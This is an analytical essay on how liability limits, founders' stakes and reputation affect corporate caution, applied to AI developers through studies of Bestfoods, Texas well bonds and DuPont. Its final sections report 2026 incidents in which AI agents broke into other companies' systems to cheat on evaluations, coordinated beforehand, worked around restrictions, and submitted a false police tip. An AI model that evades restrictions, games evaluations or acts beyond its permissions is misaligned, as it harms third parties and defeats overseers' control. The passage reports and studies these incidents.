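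Even if investors would gain from caution, their fund manager may have little reason to press for it. A manager that charges 0.1 percent a year and saves its clients $1 billion earns only another $1 million a year. Its clients may also have opposing interests. Tallarita estimates that if a climate measure hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole, many of the index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon Mobil would lose money, while other funds run by the same managers would gain. A manager that ran both a technology fund and a whole-market fund could face a similar conflict over AI. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that campaigns of this kind would make investors better off in practice. In a 2023 reply to critics, Gordon still defends the focus on portfolios but accepts that institutions and politics currently limit what fund managers can do.

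Fund managers also can't do much about a company whose founder controls the votes or whose shares they cannot buy. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index and found that insiders held more than 5 percent of the shares in two-thirds of them. Controlling shareholders are also common among the largest technology companies. A founder with enough votes can resist investors whether they want the company to be more careful or bolder.

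### What founders have at stake

A founder with 90 percent of their wealth in the developer has far more to fear from its ruin than a diversified shareholder does, but almost no financial reason to care about damage to other companies.

| | Investor with 2% of wealth in the developer | Founder with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if only the developer fails | 2% of wealth | 90% of wealth |
| Loss if 20% of all other holdings go too | 21.6% | 92% |
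| Part of that loss from other holdings | 91% | 2% |

The founder should therefore avoid bets that could ruin the company, including many that its other shareholders would welcome. But a catastrophe that also damaged the rest of the economy would worry the founder only slightly more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. Great wealth also softens the loss, since someone with $10 billion who loses 90 percent of it still has $1 billion.

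Founders would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, which gives them a reason to be cautious. How strong that reason is depends on what they hope to gain.

### How much risk a selfish person would accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g for each year that it runs, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI costs δ·v on average and brings a gain of g, so it is worth running the AI as long as

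v < g/δ.

Jones values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and people should run the AI until growing richer has raised v to 10. If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, and they should not run it at all.

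How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

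In the second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
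| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. On Jones's scale, the average American's well-being is 6 a year, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. A longer life avoids this limit by adding years. Lifetime well-being, with later years counting for less, is 325 without AI, 341.7 with faster growth, and 458 if the death rate also halves. The largest acceptable risk is the one that lowers expected lifetime well-being to 325, which is 4.9 percent for growth alone and 29 percent for growth with longer life.

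The size of the population cancels out of these calculations because everyone shares the gains and the danger equally, so the results also apply to one selfish person who discounts the future at the same rate. Jones notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble, since they have less use for more money. If γ is 2, the formula implies that a founder who consumes 100 times as much as the average American should accept only about a 1-in-2,100 chance of extinction for faster growth. But wealth does little to discourage gambling for a longer life. If AI also halved the death rate, the founder should accept a 25 percent chance of extinction, compared with 29 percent for the average person.

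The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a larger possible gain, a much longer life. In the simplest model in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), people have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. These figures are not recommendations, and the paper's later models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In many of them, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. So even a selfish founder would have a reason to pause, though an older or sicker one would want a shorter pause.

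Founders may also have more to gain than everyone else. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might receive "disproportionate profits and glory". Extra profits would matter little to someone who is already rich, but fame and power may keep their appeal. A founder who wants them could rationally accept a risk that would be too high for the average person, even though both would die if the gamble failed.

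*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Spreading safety techniques may therefore sometimes increase the danger. For example, a founder willing to accept a 25 percent risk would not launch a system with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. If safety research cut the chance to 20 percent, the founder would launch it, and the public would face a 20 percent risk instead of none.

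In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends heavily on whether AI extends life. If γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't extend life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too. In that case, a planner who cared about humanity's distant future might gamble more than a selfish founder would.

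### One life among billions

Deciding how much to spend on safety differs from deciding whether to launch, because whoever pays for a precaution shares the benefit with everyone else. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much it would be worth spending each year to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, even people who care nothing for future generations should spend 15.8 percent of output each year on reducing the risk.

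Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or too hard to reduce. Jones chose the ranges for these assumptions, so the average is not a forecast of what safety spending would achieve.

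These large sums make sense for selfish people only if everyone pays. If each of 340 million Americans contributes a dollar, each benefits from $340 million worth of safety research, but someone who pays alone benefits from only one dollar's worth. A founder is in nearly the same position, even if they value their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the usual figure. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would be worth $10 million to the founder and $3.4 trillion to Americans as a group. If it cost $100 million, a selfish founder who had to pay for it would refuse, even if they owned only a fifth of the company and so bore $20 million of the cost.

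Self-interest gives a founder even less reason to prevent a disaster that would kill only some people. Jones's model treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad, because each person has the same chance of dying. By the same reasoning, an accident with a one-in-ten chance of killing 1 percent of humanity would add only 0.1 percentage points to the founder's risk of death, about as much as five weeks of ordinary life in the model. The expected death toll would be about 8 million. A founder with a secure home and good medical care might face even less danger.

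The same reasoning applies to a president, general or dictator who controlled a dangerous AI system, since each would also have only one life of their own to protect, out of about 8 billion. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and has no such control, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom lives to 65. But Amodei's own wish to survive gives him no reason to value Haggstrom's life.

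A government can add up what safety is worth to all its citizens and tax them to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Jones concludes that AI labs' decisions impose "huge externalities" and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

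Even slight concern for strangers could matter more than a founder's fear of death. A founder who valued every other person's life at one ten-thousandth of their own would value everyone else's lives combined 800,000 times as much as their own. But few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives at risk. A founder who does care about strangers may also still hurry because they believe a rival would be less careful.

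## What happened in other industries when owners' losses were capped or uncapped

Shavell's model predicts that companies take less care when the law lowers the maximum they can lose, and more care when the law raises it. Courts and legislatures have done both, and some of their changes affected some companies but not similar ones. Economists can compare the two groups before and after such a change, a method called a natural experiment. This is better evidence than simply comparing rich and poor companies, because a poor company may have more accidents for the same reason that it is poor, such as bad management.

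### Factories after the Bestfoods ruling

Corporations often own chemical plants through subsidiaries, which are separate companies whose shares they hold. Limited liability protects the parent corporation from a subsidiary's debts, as it protects any other shareholder. In the United States, those debts can include the cost of cleaning up contaminated land under the Superfund law of 1980. An average Superfund clean-up costs $43 million, and some cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money.

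Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened after the Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' environmental cleanup costs in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Before the ruling, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay. In seven of the eleven regional circuits studied, a parent could owe money if it controlled its subsidiary or, in some of them, if it merely had the power to. In the other four, a parent owed nothing unless a judge pierced the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so a parent now pays only if a judge pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant. The ruling therefore protected parents in the seven circuits and changed little in the other four, whose plants serve as the comparison group.

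The data come from the EPA's register of toxic emissions for 1994 to 2003 and cover 6,953 parent corporations with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel found that emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the newly protected plants, compared with the others, in the five years after the ruling. The rise was about 17 percent at plants whose parent was publicly traded. Emissions did not increase at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling. There was also no clear change in emissions to air or water, which Superfund clean-ups mostly do not address.

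Plants polluted more because they made fewer changes to their equipment and processes to reduce waste. Output and employment hardly moved, so extra production does not explain the increase. In an average year, plants made such a change for about 5 percent of the chemicals they reported, and the ruling lowered that share by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. They did not cut back on measures such as record keeping and maintenance schedules, which presumably cost less.

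Nearly all the response came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, and it was larger when the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. That fits the argument that a company near ruin worries less about future bills. But the affected and unaffected plants were less alike within these smaller groups. Akey and Appel also cite several studies of other industries in which distressed companies did not take bigger risks.

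Investors seem to have expected the protection to be worth something. Shares in parent companies with many affected plants rose roughly 1 percent more than other parents' shares in the days after the Court heard arguments, though investors did not react to the decision itself.

The main weakness of the study is its measure of pollution. Companies report their own emissions, and almost 85 percent of the entries show nothing released into the ground. To deal with the zeros, Akey and Appel added one pound to every entry before taking the logarithm, so the 5 to 9 percent increase is not a rise in total tons of waste. Plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling show a similar rise on the same measure, so the zeros probably do not explain the result.

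The ruling also only slightly reduced what parent companies could lose. It mattered only if a subsidiary could not pay, and another federal law still regulated waste at working plants. The study is therefore good evidence that companies respond to a lower limit on their losses, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond to a much lower limit.

### Oil wells after Texas required bonds

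Texas changed the incentive in the opposite direction. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). An operator whose wells have stopped producing may do better to go bankrupt and leave them to the state as "orphan" wells.

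In June 2001 the Texas legislature voted to make every oil and gas operator post a bond or similar security. Under a bond, a surety company promises to pay the state if the operator fails to plug its wells. The surety charges the operator a premium and has a reason to check the operator's finances and safety record first. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each operator had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so operators could not delay compliance.

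In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to measure how much the option of bankruptcy had affected the industry. More than 8,000 operators produced oil or gas in the six years before the rule. Four-fifths of them took in about $1 million a year or less, while the largest took in $2.3 billion. The table shows the percentage of operators already producing before 1997 that left the business each year.

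| Size of operator | Year before the rule | Year the rule came in | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After allowing for oil prices and the time of year, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent. Operators that left after the rule abandoned 65 percent fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated than those that left before it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry and by a third among the smaller operators. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

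Large operators' violations hardly changed, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. The improvement came partly from small operators becoming more careful and partly from those with the worst records leaving. Small operators cut their output by about 5 percent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

The estimates for orphan wells, violations and blowouts rest mainly on a comparison of Texas before and after the law, so some other change around 2001 could be responsible. Boomhower checked the regulator's other new rules and found that they were mostly procedural. When he also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform, the share of departing operators that left orphan wells still fell by about the same amount. The estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent and became much less certain.

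The blowout result is the weakest of the three for another reason. The lawyer McFarland explains in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that the bond guarantees the plugging of wells, which is not the same as paying for a blowout. Boomhower also measures the fall in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before any operator had to comply. Some operators may have been improving their records before they approached a surety, but the early start makes it harder to rule out other causes.

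The bonds were surprisingly small for such large effects. According to McFarland, an operator with up to ten wells needed a bond of only $25,000. Plugging ten wells would cost at least $200,000 at the typical prices above, so the bond would cover at most an eighth of that. Perhaps the sureties' vetting of operators mattered more than the size of the bond, or perhaps many operators earned so little that even a modest premium made the business not worth continuing. Either way, a requirement that covered only part of the harm pushed out many of the operators with the least to lose.

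*Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that in 11 of them the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. In Texas, taxpayers still pay when an operator goes bankrupt before closing its wells, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells that spew methane* (2025).

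### Handing the hazard to a smaller company

A rich company that could be liable for large losses from dangerous work can also pass that work to a company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities leads companies to split off the hazardous stages of production, and they linked this to the entry of small companies into dangerous industries. They compared industries over a period of growing liability, without a single legal change that affected only some companies, so small companies may have multiplied for other reasons. The number of companies also does not show whether more people were hurt.

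More direct evidence comes from oil and gas. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells change operators in a typical year. The wells that earn least change hands most often, and they tend to go to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. Those that large firms sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than those that large firms kept.

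The owners chose which wells to sell, so this is not a natural experiment. Small firms often have lower costs and can keep an old well going for longer, which is a legitimate reason to sell to them. Armitage and colleagues found that wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But lower costs cannot easily explain why small firms left so many wells unplugged after production had stopped.

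Parent companies can get a similar result without selling anything, by leaving little money in the subsidiary that does the dangerous work. After the Bestfoods ruling, the share of affected subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Akey and Appel suggest that parents may have put less capital into these subsidiaries, although the costs of cleaning up the extra pollution could also have hurt their credit.

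An AI developer could do the same by running its riskiest agents through a thinly funded subsidiary, or by licensing a model to a small company that deploys it. Licensing would protect the developer only if courts held only the deployer liable, which is now in dispute. It would also be a less complete break than selling a well. A developer that still hosted the model on its own computers could see what the agents were doing and stop them, so a court might be less willing to excuse it.

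### Bankers with their own wealth at risk

Pollution bills and well-plugging costs fall on companies. Nineteenth-century marriage law in New England offers a way to test a separate question, whether the people who run a company become more careful when their own property is at stake. Under the older rules, a husband generally controlled his wife's property, so his creditors could often take it. New England states then passed laws that protected a wife's property if the couple married afterwards. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have quite different amounts of household wealth at risk, depending on when they married.

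*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced the managers' liability. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. During the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, they also lost more capital and deposits. The differences were largest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

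These results are fairly strong evidence that personal liability made bankers careful. Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, which might explain some of the risk-taking, and the banks that hired them may have been different to begin with. But neither possibility readily explains why the effects were larger where more household wealth was protected from creditors.

Having their own money at stake does not seem to have made bank chief executives more careful before the 2008 financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that American banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests had been more closely tied to shareholders' beforehand, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crash, and many lost a great deal of money.

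Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, came out well ahead. From 2000 onwards they had taken out so much in bonuses and share sales that they made money overall, even after their remaining shares had lost most of their value. The paper disputes the common belief that bank executives were ruined along with their banks. An executive can lose nearly all of a shareholding worth hundreds of millions of dollars and still have another fortune in the bank, and incentives depend on how much the executive would have left.

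Neither study of the 2008 crisis could use a change in the law to isolate the effect of executives' stakes. Boards may have given larger stakes to executives at banks that were riskier for other reasons, which would hide any benefit from the stakes. Still, a difference in incentives may explain why the New England bankers behaved differently from the modern ones. A banker whose household property was exposed had more to lose if the bank failed, but nothing extra to gain if a gamble succeeded. A chief executive with more shares had more to lose and also more to gain. If shareholders in an indebted bank want it to take risks, a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder will want that too.

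Akey and Appel's results on pay partly support this. The rise in pollution after Bestfoods came from companies whose executives gained when the share price became more volatile, as holders of stock options do. How much they gained from a rise in the share price made no difference. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks that paid their chief executives more in options did not perform worse in the crisis, so the evidence on options is mixed.

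Another possibility is that the executives of 2008 did not see the danger. Someone who holds on to shares through a crash has probably misjudged the risk, and a large stake cannot deter anyone from taking a risk they don't believe exists. Trout lists overconfident and optimistic founders among the AI industry's problems.

An AI founder is more like a modern bank chief than a New England banker. The founder owns shares that could multiply in value, does not owe the company's debts, and may be able to sell some of the shares long before anything goes wrong. A ruler who could lose their home and freedom as well as their office is more like the New England bankers, though rulers can be overconfident too.

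### Trillion-dollar companies and start-ups

In the Texas study, large drillers behaved much the same before and after the law. They could already pay for the damage they did, so the bond changed little for them. A trillion-dollar AI company is in the same position when it can pay for the harm it causes. When the harm is more than even the largest AI company could pay for, the small drillers are the better comparison for all of them. Three-fifths of the Texas operators took in less than about $250,000 a year, and one of them with ten dry wells might have faced a plugging bill of $200,000 to $1.8 million. A developer worth $1.5 trillion whose system did $20 trillion of damage would be in similar trouble, because it could not cover the damage.

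The Bestfoods study bears more directly on the largest AI companies, because its publicly traded parent companies responded most strongly. Many were large corporations with legal departments, public reputations and regulators to answer to, yet their plants still cut back on expensive precautions when the law let them, while keeping up their records and maintenance schedules. If AI companies behaved the same way, an outsider who checked their written procedures might not notice that they were spending less on monitoring or on long tests before release.

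Start-ups, particularly those about to run out of money, are more like the small drillers and the weak subsidiaries. The Texas experience suggests that if start-ups had to buy insurance that reflected their risks, some would close and the rest would take more care. But a promising start-up has a large franchise value to protect, unlike a driller with dry wells. The Texas results may therefore overstate how careless such a start-up would be, though they fit one whose prospects have collapsed.

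When small drillers left the business, larger firms with better environmental records took over their production. Nobody knows whether AI development would also shift to safer companies. Large developers may have better safety teams, but they also build the most capable systems. Driving out small companies would do little for safety if the largest ones caused the worst accidents.

The harms in these studies were also common enough to count. Texas inspectors recorded violations every month, and orphan wells stay in the ground, where they can be counted. A surety could judge how careful a driller was from its past conduct. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose a change in the law made five developers less careful and doubled each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. There would still be a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe over the next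 ten years. A study like Boomhower's could not detect the change, and an insurer would have trouble pricing the added risk.

Managers may also respond less to liability when catastrophes are rare. Plant managers in the 1990s had seen other companies go bankrupt over Superfund claims. An AI company's managers have never seen anyone pay for an AI catastrophe, and if they think the chance of one is negligible, raising the amount they would owe may change little. But the gap between what an AI company owns and the harm it could do is far wider than the one the Supreme Court altered in 1998. The first difference may make the effect of liability smaller for AI companies and the second may make it larger, so neither the 5 to 9 percent from Bestfoods nor the 65 percent from Texas can serve as an estimate for AI.

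The drillers and factory owners also knew what precautions to take, like plugging a well with cement or refitting a production line to waste less. Some AI precautions are equally familiar, such as limiting what an agent can access, and the studies give good reason to expect companies to spend too little on these when someone else would bear the loss. The studies are weaker evidence of how companies will treat research into problems that nobody has solved.

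## Whether markets and customers punish companies for harm to outsiders

The drillers and factory owners responded to what the law could take from them. Customers, lenders and staff can also impose losses on a company, by leaving or by asking for better terms. If they did this whenever a company harmed outsiders, an AI developer would have a reason to prevent a loss of control even where no court could make it pay. Economists have measured how much companies in other industries lose this way, and the amount depends largely on who was harmed.

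### Measuring a lost reputation

The usual method is an event study, which examines a company's share price around the day bad news about it comes out. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally rise and fall with the market. On the day a regulator accuses it of wrongdoing, the market falls 1 percent and its shares fall 6 percent. Investors expect the news to cost the company the extra 5 percent, or $500 million. If fines and compensation come to $150 million, economists usually attribute the other $350 million to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers to buy less and lenders to charge more.

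Because this method counts whatever is left over as reputation, it can mislabel other losses, such as the profits from an illegal practice that the company must now give up. With accounting fraud, part of the fall in share price only removes what the false accounts had added. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) allows for that correction in a study of all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38 percent of their value as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was the correction, 9 percent of it was expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds, or about 25 percent of a company's value, was lost reputation.

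Reputation seems to matter much less after pollution. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares also fell, but by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to a summary with the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, the data cover 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. When cases that first became public at settlement are left out, about a fifth of the loss in share value might have been reputational, but that was too little to distinguish from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty, even though customers may care more about pollution now than they did between 1980 and 2000.

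Fraud and pollution differ in more than their victims, so comparing cases within one industry is more informative. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines 40 British cases of financial misconduct, most at financial companies. At the time, British regulators announced a case only after they had finished investigating and set the penalty, so investors did not have to guess how large the penalty would be. The table shows each loss as a percentage of the company's value.

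| Misconduct | Fall in value | Legal penalties | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (US) | 38% | 3.3% | 25% |
| Wrongs against customers or investors (UK) | 2.6% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Financial wrongs against third parties (UK) | none found | 0.2% | none found |
| Environmental violations with known penalties (US) | 0.6% | 2.3% | none found |

The British third-party cases included weak checks against money laundering and failures to report trades. Regulators fined these companies slightly more, relative to their value, than those that had wronged customers or investors, so smaller fines do not explain why their shares held up. But with only 14 such cases, a reputational loss of 1 or 2 percent could easily have gone undetected.

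The usual explanation is that trading partners respond to what a company's conduct implies for them. A customer whose bank has sold them a misleading investment has reason to expect worse treatment in future and may leave, but if the bank has failed to stop a money launderer, the customer still gets the same account on the same terms. Some customers may object on principle, but in these studies too few did to affect the share price. If AI companies' customers behave the same way, nearly all the deterrence against harming strangers will have to come from fines and damages.

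### DuPont's decision in 1984

Deterrence depends on what managers expected before the news came out, whereas share prices reflect what investors thought afterward. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) has unusually good evidence of managers' expectations, drawn from thousands of internal documents from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont.

DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in the environment. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. They could stop using it or install an incinerator to reduce emissions. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total of about $19 million valued as of 1984. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, counting only six diseases and no environmental damage.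 DuPont doubled production without installing the incinerator.

DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they do not seem to have overlooked the risk. But legal penalties decades away do little to deter companies. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017. Discounted to 1984 at that year's interest rate of 9.8 percent, the 2017 payment was worth only about $31 million, and all the payments together about $100 million. A manager who cared only about shareholders' money would have bought the $19 million incinerator only if the chance of being caught was above 19 percent.

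Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's executives thought the chance was that high, because exposing the company took a good deal of luck. The neighbours' lawyer normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont had trained its staff not to write down what they knew about PFOA, but the lawyer who gave the training discussed it in emails that remained on the company's servers. These details are good evidence that DuPont might easily have escaped exposure, but they don't establish what its executives believed in 1984.

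The 19 percent figure leaves out damage to reputation. If the executives had expected reputational losses as large as the legal payments, a chance of about 9 percent would have been enough to justify the incinerator. But they had little to fear personally. By 2003, when the press began paying serious attention, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not name the business executives responsible. Chad Holliday, DuPont's chief executive for most of the 2000s, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which cited his commitment to sustainability. DuPont also moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and referred journalists' questions to it.

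DuPont is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often companies behave this way. Shapira and Zingales conclude from it that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. An AI agent that shut down a power grid would do immediate harm, and the executives responsible would probably still be in their jobs. But a decision to spend less on control looks more like DuPont's, because it might hurt nobody for years and outsiders would have trouble finding out about it.

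### Why AI customers might care about strangers

Fraud may be a better guide than pollution to how customers would respond if an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers, because the same fault could also threaten them. Pollution is different because a Teflon pan works equally well whether or not the factory has polluted a river. Businesses give AI agents access to their code, their customers' records and sometimes their money, and many of them use the same model. A bank that reads about an agent attacking another company therefore has good reason to worry about its own agent.

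Buyers also cannot tell from inspecting a model how it will behave in every situation, so they have to trust the developer. Karpoff and colleagues found that reputational losses after fraud were larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are promises that trading partners rely on but cannot enforce. An AI developer's promise that its agents will do as they are told is partly an implicit contract. Anthropic's share prospectus presents safety as a selling point, and a company that does this should lose more from a visible failure than one that never claimed to be safe.

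If a developer worth $1 trillion lost the same share of its value to reputational damage as the British companies that wronged their customers or investors, it would lose $23 billion. At the rate for American companies with false accounts, it would lose about $250 billion. Both losses exceed the $20 billion that Trout considers the most insurance any company can buy. The American figure is probably too high for a large developer, because many of the companies in that study did not survive, and Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value.

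A good reputation can protect a company as well as discipline it. Shapira and Zingales argue that people tend to treat bad news about an admired company as a one-off mistake, and that DuPont invested heavily in its image as a responsible business. An AI developer known for safety might get the same benefit of the doubt.

Shareholders also cannot lose more than the company is worth when customers leave, and its franchise value already includes the sales it would lose after a catastrophe. Reputation therefore adds most to deterrence when an incident is small enough for the company to survive, such as an early sign of a more serious danger.

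### The break-ins of 2026

Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that two OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI came forward the following week. If it had kept quiet, customers might never have known which developer to blame.

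*AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack, and that members of Congress were demanding urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Anthropic's own agents had also broken into other companies. On 9 October it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken more unintended actions, this time on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".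 Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither company's sales collapsed. OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, but it still took in about $5.4 billion more than in the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says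 it is growing rapidly.

Investors also remained willing to buy. On 19 November, six weeks after its disclosure, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

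The timing does not establish that investors were indifferent to the incidents. An event study needs a share price from before the news, and neither company's shares traded publicly when the incidents came to light. Anthropic's investors knew about the incidents in November, so the offer price already included any discount they wanted. An event study would be possible for Meta, which disclosed a similar break-in, although its share price depends on much besides AI agents.

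Revenue is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, but even if the incidents cost it a tenth of that quarter's sales, growth would have slowed to 63 percent without them. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, which may be because customers worried about control or because they preferred a rival's products. Anthropic is a poor comparison for OpenAI because both had similar incidents, so switching between them would not have let a customer avoid developers whose agents had broken into other companies.

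The incidents also did little lasting damage that anyone has reported, so even customers who cared about strangers had limited reason to leave. Still, judging by the sales figures, customers do not seem to have treated a break-in at someone else's company as a reason to stop buying agents altogether. This is evidence against the most optimistic version of the argument that AI is different, which holds that a developer would lose much of its business after any visible loss of control.

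### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

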